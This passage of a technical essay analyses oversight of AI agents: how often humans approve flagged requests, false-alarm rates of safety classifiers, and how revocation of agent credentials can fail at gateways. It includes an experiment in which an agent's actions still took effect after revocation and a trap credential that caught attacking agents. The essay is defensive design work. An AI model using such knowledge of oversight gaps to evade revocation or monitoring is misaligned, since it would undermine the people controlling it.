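|---|---|---|---|
| A person sees every request | 100% | 13.6% | 86.4% |
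| The same, after 50 or more prompts | 100% | 5% | 95% |
| Ghosh's model reviewer flags requests for a person | 58.3% | 13.6% | 92.1% |
| Anthropic's classifier flags requests for a person | 89% | 14.6% | 87% |
| The same, but the person is very attentive | 89% | 90% | 19.9% |

(The 14.6% is the testers' rejection rate for the commands that the classifier blocked, 137 of 937.)

Improving the agent barely helps if people approve nearly everything. Even if an agent flagged every bad request, 86.4% would still go through. However, the testers saw ordinary prompts, not warnings that a classifier had found something wrong. Rare, specific warnings would presumably stop more bad requests, though this experiment didn't measure how many more.

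An agent can also refuse some requests. If it refuses a share *r* of bad requests and asks about a share *a*, and people catch a share *h* of the ones they are asked about, then 1 − r − ah gets through. When *h* is 13.6%, refusing stops about seven times as many bad requests as asking. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and let through 11%. If it had passed those it blocked to the testers instead, 87% of all the dangerous commands would have gone through.

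This is a strong argument for refusing whatever the agent can confidently recognise as forbidden, but not for refusing everything doubtful, because honest requests can look doubtful too.

### Why most questions are false alarms

Let *b* be the share of all requests that are bad, and *f* the share of honest requests that the agent flags by mistake. The proportion of flagged requests that are really bad is

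ab / (ab + f(1 − b))

Anthropic measured *f* on 10,000 actions by agents that its own employees were using. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%, which sounds excellent. Combined with the 17% miss rate, it gives these results for 10,000 requests:

| Bad requests in 10,000 | Bad requests flagged | Honest requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
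| 1 | 0.83 | 40 | 2% |

In the last row, the user gets 48 false alarms for every real alarm. A developer whose agent makes 200 such requests a day would see a question on most days, but a justified one only about every two months. By then she would have good reason to expect the next question to be another false alarm.

A more sensitive agent makes this worse. The classifier works in two stages, and the first alone misses only 6.6% of bad actions but wrongly flags 8.5% of legitimate ones. If the software passed everything the first stage flagged to the user, she would get about 850 false alarms in 10,000 requests. If ten of those requests were bad, she would see nine of the ten instead of eight. Anthropic has the second stage reconsider the flags before anything is blocked, and after a mistaken block the agent usually just has to try again.

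The right value of *b* depends on where the agent works. It may be tiny for a developer's own project, but an agent reading a dishonest shop's pages could encounter a bad request on every visit. The same question deserves more attention there, and the trusted surface could show the user that the agent has been reading pages from a shop she has never used.

### When a question is worth asking

Step-up approval, a fresh human approval for one high-risk action, makes sense if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of the interruption:

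pLh > c

Here *p* is the probability that the flagged request is bad, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *h* the chance that the person catches it and *c* the cost of her time.

Ana would overpay by $53 for the $148 shoes. If a question takes 50 cents' worth of her attention and she catches 13.6% of bad requests, asking is worthwhile only when *p*, the probability that the request is bad, is above 6.9%. If she catches 90%, asking is worthwhile when *p* is above about 1%. A well-written question that helps her catch more bad requests can therefore be worth asking at a lower *p*.

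Clause 14 would cost the manufacturer €15,750 over the last nine months of the contract. Asking the purchasing manager is worthwhile once *p* passes 1.2%, even if the manager spends €25 worth of time on it and is no more alert than the testers. The same reasoning applies to other acts with large or permanent effects, such as a payment to a new account or a public software release. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their companies run on.

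It is also harder to approve something without reading it when approval means typing an answer rather than pressing "Approve". For clause 14, the agent could quote the clause, explain that the supplier may raise the price every quarter, and ask the manager for the highest price she would accept. The trusted surface would then require her to type a number or reject the clause.

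## How quickly can an agent's authority be withdrawn?

Some bad requests will get past both the agent and its user. When someone notices, the user has to stop the agent before it signs anything else. This is hard to do quickly, because each verifier will keep accepting the agent's credential until it expires or the verifier receives notice of the withdrawal.

### Ways to end authority

The simplest way is expiry, as in AP2's mandates. Nobody has to send the verifier anything, but the user can't bring the date forward.

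An issuer can end a credential early by publishing a list of revoked credentials that verifiers download periodically, but the list is always slightly out of date. Verifiers can instead ask the issuer about each credential when they receive it. The answer is current, but every request takes longer, and the verifier needs a rule for when the issuer doesn't reply. If it accepts the credential anyway, an attacker who can block the connection keeps access. If it refuses, an outage at the issuer also stops honest agents.

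In OAuth, an application can ask the server that issued a token to revoke it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires the server to invalidate the token immediately, but acknowledges a "propagation delay" during which some servers have received the update and others haven't. The length of the delay depends on the kind of token. Some tokens are reference numbers that a service has to look up with the issuer, so revocation takes effect at the next lookup. Others are self-contained, so the service reads the permissions from the token without contacting the issuer. A revoked token of this kind may keep working until it expires, unless the companies have built a separate channel for reporting revocations.

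A common compromise is to issue access tokens that last minutes, along with a refresh token that the application uses to get new ones. Revoking the refresh token stops the application from getting more access tokens. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that revokes all of a user's tokens. This would help a purchasing manager who knows that one of her agents is misusing her account but not which one.

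With shared security signals, a login provider tells services about a problem without waiting for them to ask, but only if they subscribe. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final standards for these messages in September 2025, and lists Apple, IBM and Okta among the companies that have adopted them. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a July 2026 draft, sets out the minimum that two systems need to exchange messages such as "this session has been revoked".

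Finally, whoever stores the agent's key can destroy it. The agent then can't make new signatures, even if no verifier has received notice of the withdrawal. This works well for a key in secure hardware, but not if a thief has already copied it.

| Method | Who has to learn of it | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nobody | The credential, until its date |
| Revocation list | Every verifier | The credential, at verifiers with an old list |
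| Status check | The issuer | The credential, at verifiers that accept it when the issuer doesn't reply |
| OAuth revocation | The issuing server, and any service that doesn't look tokens up | Self-contained access tokens |
| Shared signals | Every service that accepts the agent | The agent's access wherever the message doesn't arrive |
| Destroying the key | Whoever stores the key | Copies of the key, and tokens the agent already has |

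### Authority the agent has passed on

Suppose the manufacturer's buying agent and its warehouse agent have both authorised a freight agent to book lorries, and the freight agent has authorised an agent at a haulage company. The manager then withdraws the authority that the buying agent gave the freight agent.

If her software revokes everything below that grant, the warehouse loses its lorries too. If the warehouse had never authorised the freight agent, the software could instead revoke too little. If it could revoke only within the manufacturer's own systems, it would stop the freight agent but not the agent at the haulage company.

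Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule that avoids both mistakes. Let *G* be the network of all grants, *e* the grant that the manager withdraws, and *reach(G)* the set of agents that some chain of valid grants connects to a principal. The agents that should lose their authority are

T = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

which means those that were connected before and no longer are. In 500 recorded runs of multi-agent workflows, the rule preserved all 320 cases in which a shared agent still had another valid grant. Revoking everything below the withdrawn grant would have cut off every one of them.

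Software has to apply the rule to simultaneous withdrawals as a group. If the manager withdraws both grants to the freight agent and the software examines them separately, it finds each time that the other grant still authorizes the agent, so it revokes nobody's authority. The rule also assumes that one valid grant is enough, so it doesn't suit an agent that needs two approvals. It determines who should lose authority, but not how they or their verifiers find out.

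In one design, each token refers to the token it came from, so a verifier can check the whole chain. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out that this allows revocation at any level, but that each additional level adds delay.

Even then, work that has already started may continue. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case that applies well to the lorries. The manager cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the token, and sees that the program has ended. But the freight agent has already put a booking in the haulage company's queue, and an hour later the company's system confirms it without checking the token again.

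Zhu and Wang propose that each company block the withdrawn authority at the point where an action takes effect, and account for every message still in transit. In their tests, cancelling a task or withdrawing the authority at its source didn't stop an action that the agent had already scheduled, but adding the blocks did. If a company can't report whether it has installed its block, the system must give the result as "indeterminate" rather than assume success after a certain time.

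### How much damage can happen first

If the credential has a spending limit, the possible loss *D* after an attacker takes control is

D ≤ min(B, r(tₙ + tₑ))

where *B* is the remaining budget, *r* the fastest rate at which the agent can spend, *tₙ* the time until someone notices, and *tₑ* the time from then until every verifier refuses the credential. If the credential expires for good before that, the loss stops at expiry.

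Take an agent that can spend $10 a minute and has $5,000 left. The attacker takes over just after the agent has received a new credential:

| | Ten-minute credential | One-day credential |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can't renew it, and nobody notices | $100 | $5,000 |
| The agent renews it automatically, and the owner blocks renewal after two hours | $1,300 | $5,000 |
| The same, but she also revokes the current credential, and this takes five minutes to reach every verifier | $1,250 | $1,250 |

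In the first row, the one-day credential would allow $14,400 of spending, so only the budget limits the loss. A short lifetime doesn't help anyone notice the problem, so in the second row the agent keeps getting new credentials for two hours, and the last one works for up to ten more minutes. In the third row, the lifetime makes no difference because revocation ends both credentials before they expire. A short lifetime therefore mainly limits the loss when revocation fails or arrives late. Noticing after half an hour instead of two hours would save far more, cutting the loss in the last row to $350.

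*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting how many actions a credential allows instead of how long it lasts. In a simulation, an agent kept making 100 requests per unit of time after its owner revoked its credential. With a credential that lasted 60 units, it made 6,000 unauthorised requests. A revocation message sent immediately but arriving five units later reduced this to 500, and a credential limited to 50 requests reduced it to 50. These totals follow directly from the simulation's settings, so they illustrate the arithmetic but don't test it. The choice of method also matters less for slower agents. In a simulated bank where agents acted far less often, every method allowed an average of between 15 and 35 unauthorised requests.

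Software can sometimes detect misuse faster than a person would. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a test in which attacking agents found a fake credential that no legitimate program should use. The system revoked three agents' access the first time they used the credential, 39 to 59 seconds after they received it, and refused their next 58 requests. But in another run, a legitimate agent that already had the right key used the fake one instead and lost its access.

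None of this helps much if a single act does the harm. The manufacturer's agent needs only one signature to accept clause 14, so it could do so even with a credential that lasts ten seconds or allows one request. Parakhin points out that revocation also doesn't erase what an agent has already read. If it has read 50 customer records, they may still be in its context.

### When is revocation finished?

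The time *tₑ* is easy to underestimate, because systems often report success before every verifier has acted. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied this with tool gateways, programs that stand between agents and services such as databases. To save time, each gateway keeps its own copy of the agents' permissions. The researchers divide a revocation into six stages:

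- **C0:** The issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** The issuer's system puts a signed message in a queue.
- **C2:** The receiving system acknowledges the message.
- **C3:** The receiver checks the message and stores it permanently.
- **C4:** Every gateway starts refusing the agent and sends a receipt to confirm it.
- **C5:** None of the agent's forbidden actions takes effect during a set period afterwards.

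Records of the first four stages, C0 to C3, are not enough to tell whether a revocation has worked. Two runs can have identical records up to C3 and end differently. In the first, every gateway receives the revocation and refuses the agent. In the second, the connection between the receiver and one gateway fails, and that gateway lets an action through. A program that sees only the first four stages must report the same result for both. If it reports success, it is wrong about the second run, and if it doesn't, it can never confirm the first. To tell them apart, it needs evidence from the gateways and the services behind them, or a guarantee that a gateway without up-to-date revocation information will refuse the agent.

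The main experiment used 16 rented servers, including two receivers, A and B, with four gateways each. Keycloak, a widely used login server, sent real revocation messages to both receivers. The gateways then handled 225 calls, each of which would create a file or a database row.

When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225 calls. The researchers then blocked only the connection from receiver B to its gateways. Receiver B still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the process had reached C3. Its four gateways did not receive the revocation, and 112 of the 225 calls took effect, creating 56 files and 56 database rows. Once the block was removed, the gateways again refused every call. The researchers repeated the test 30 times, then another 30 times on a fresh set of servers, and got the same numbers each time.

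The 49.78% share results from the experiment's design and doesn't estimate how often revocation fails in practice. The researchers had assigned 112 of the calls to receiver B's gateways before the experiment began, so cutting off those gateways was certain to produce that share. If they had cut off a single gateway, the share would have been about 12%. The 60 identical repetitions are very strong evidence for the mechanism, but they don't measure how often such a connection breaks at a real company.

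In that experiment the calls came from a fixed list. A real agent might give up after a refusal or try something else, so Liu and colleagues also ran one that chose each step itself. It used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition, and the revocation came just after its first action:

| | Later calls | Calls allowed | Changes to files or databases |
|---|---|---|---|
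| The revocation reached the gateway | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| The revocation stopped at the receiver | 344 | 344 | 145 |

The agent made far fewer calls when the gateway refused them, so the two rows aren't directly comparable. The agent was also weak, passing the benchmark's own check in only four of 60 runs. But the result shows that the gap matters for an agent that reacts to what happens, as well as for a scripted list of calls.

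If receiver B has acknowledged a message it missed, it can't get it again by asking for undelivered messages, because Keycloak counts acknowledged messages as delivered. Checking with the issuer on every request avoids this problem, but in a simulation with 1,000 gateways it took 600 messages per gateway, compared with about eight for a system that sent revocations out and had gateways pass on any that others had missed. If the gateways refused requests whenever the check failed, they also lost 20% of legitimate use.

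A screen that shows "revoked" should also show which stage the revocation has reached. For a high-impact task, the company can hold all new actions until every gateway has sent its receipt.

### Signatures the agent has already made

Revoking an agent's authority normally affects only what the agent signs afterwards. If a manufacturer's agent had authority to sign a packaging contract on Monday, the contract usually still binds the manufacturer after a manager withdraws that authority on Wednesday, just as it would if an employee had signed it and then left the company. Otherwise customers could escape a contract by withdrawing the agent's authority, and suppliers could not rely on its signature.

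The rule depends on knowing when the agent signed. A thief with a copy of its key could sign a contract on Friday and date it Monday. Barker (2009) warns that a date inside a signed message gives no assurance unless the verifier can trust its source. The packaging company can get better evidence from a timestamp authority, an independent service that signs the time *t* together with a hash of the signature *s*:

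Sign(sk_T, H(s) ‖ t)

This proves that the signature existed by *t*. To show that it isn't older than it appears, the packaging company can give the agent a nonce to include in what it signs.

According to *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a thief's signatures look exactly like legitimate ones between the theft of a key and its revocation. If someone stole the key on Monday and the manager revoked it on Wednesday, a contract forged on Tuesday would have an accurate timestamp, which wouldn't show that the key had been stolen. The manufacturer would have to prove the theft another way.

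Code hosts also have to decide whether old signatures still count after a developer replaces a key or leaves a company. GitHub used to check a commit's signature when someone viewed it, so an old commit could lose its "Verified" badge after a key change or even an outage. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* describes a system that checks the signature when the commit first arrives and keeps the result permanently, even if the developer later revokes the key. Anyone can see the time of the check by hovering over the badge.

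Keeping the badge after a key is revoked makes sense for legitimate commits, since a developer's change of laptop shouldn't cast doubt on years of work. But a malicious commit that a thief's agent pushed before the revocation keeps its badge too. The maintainers have to work out when the theft happened and review everything GitHub verified with that key from then on. The recorded time is when GitHub verified the commit, which may differ from the time the developer's machine gave it. For commits older than the new system, it can be the first time someone viewed them after the system was introduced.

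### When the algorithm itself grows old

A large enough quantum computer could break the mathematics behind most signatures in use today, letting its owner calculate a private key from the public one and forge signatures with any date. NIST will disallow the vulnerable algorithms after 2035, with an earlier milestone of 2031 for digital signatures in the US government, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

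In December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption and to make their algorithms easy to replace, although officials saw no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). A day later, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its newer standards but that organisations should "aggressively accelerate" their move to them.

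Encrypted data is already at risk because adversaries are collecting it now to read later, according to the NSA warning reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). The risk to signatures comes later, when forgery becomes possible. Nobody will be able to fake a payment that Ana's bank checked and settled years earlier, but if the packaging companies are still arguing about clause 14 by then, the old signature alone will no longer show who agreed to what.

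The supplier can prevent this by getting a new timestamp, made with a newer algorithm, while the old signature is still trustworthy. The timestamp should cover the contract, the signature, the manager's mandate, and the certificates and revocation records from the time of signing. Even if someone can later forge the old signature, they can't produce a timestamp from before the forgery was possible.

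### Short-lived credentials and long tasks

If a developer leaves an agent working for eight hours overnight, the agent needs 48 ten-minute credentials in a row. She won't be awake to approve them, so software has to renew them. If the software renews them unconditionally, an attacker who controls the agent also gets a new credential every ten minutes. Renewal protects her only if the issuer checks something each time, such as whether she has ended the task, how much of the budget remains, or whether a monitor has raised an alarm.

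Short lifetimes also make the agent depend on the issuer. If the issuer is down for fifteen minutes at three in the morning, an agent with a ten-minute credential has to stop, and the developer may wake up to half-finished work. An agent with a one-day credential could carry on. The longer credential seems better for an agent that can only add commits to a separate branch, because the developer can discard the branch in the morning.

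Ana's mandate has to last 48 hours, but every purchase under it goes through her credential provider. If the provider keeps a record of cancelled mandates, Ana can cancel hers by telling the provider, without contacting either shop. Her agent can then wait the full two days, and she doesn't have to remain at risk for the rest of that time if she changes her mind.

The manufacturer has no such company in the middle, so each of the three suppliers checks the agent's two-week mandate on its own. Because the agent will sign at most one contract in those two weeks, a status check is simpler than having the manager issue a new mandate every ten minutes. The mandate gives an address where a supplier must check its status just before relying on the signature, and the supplier refuses the signature if nobody answers. A delay of a few seconds, or even a day, matters little for a €126,000 contract.
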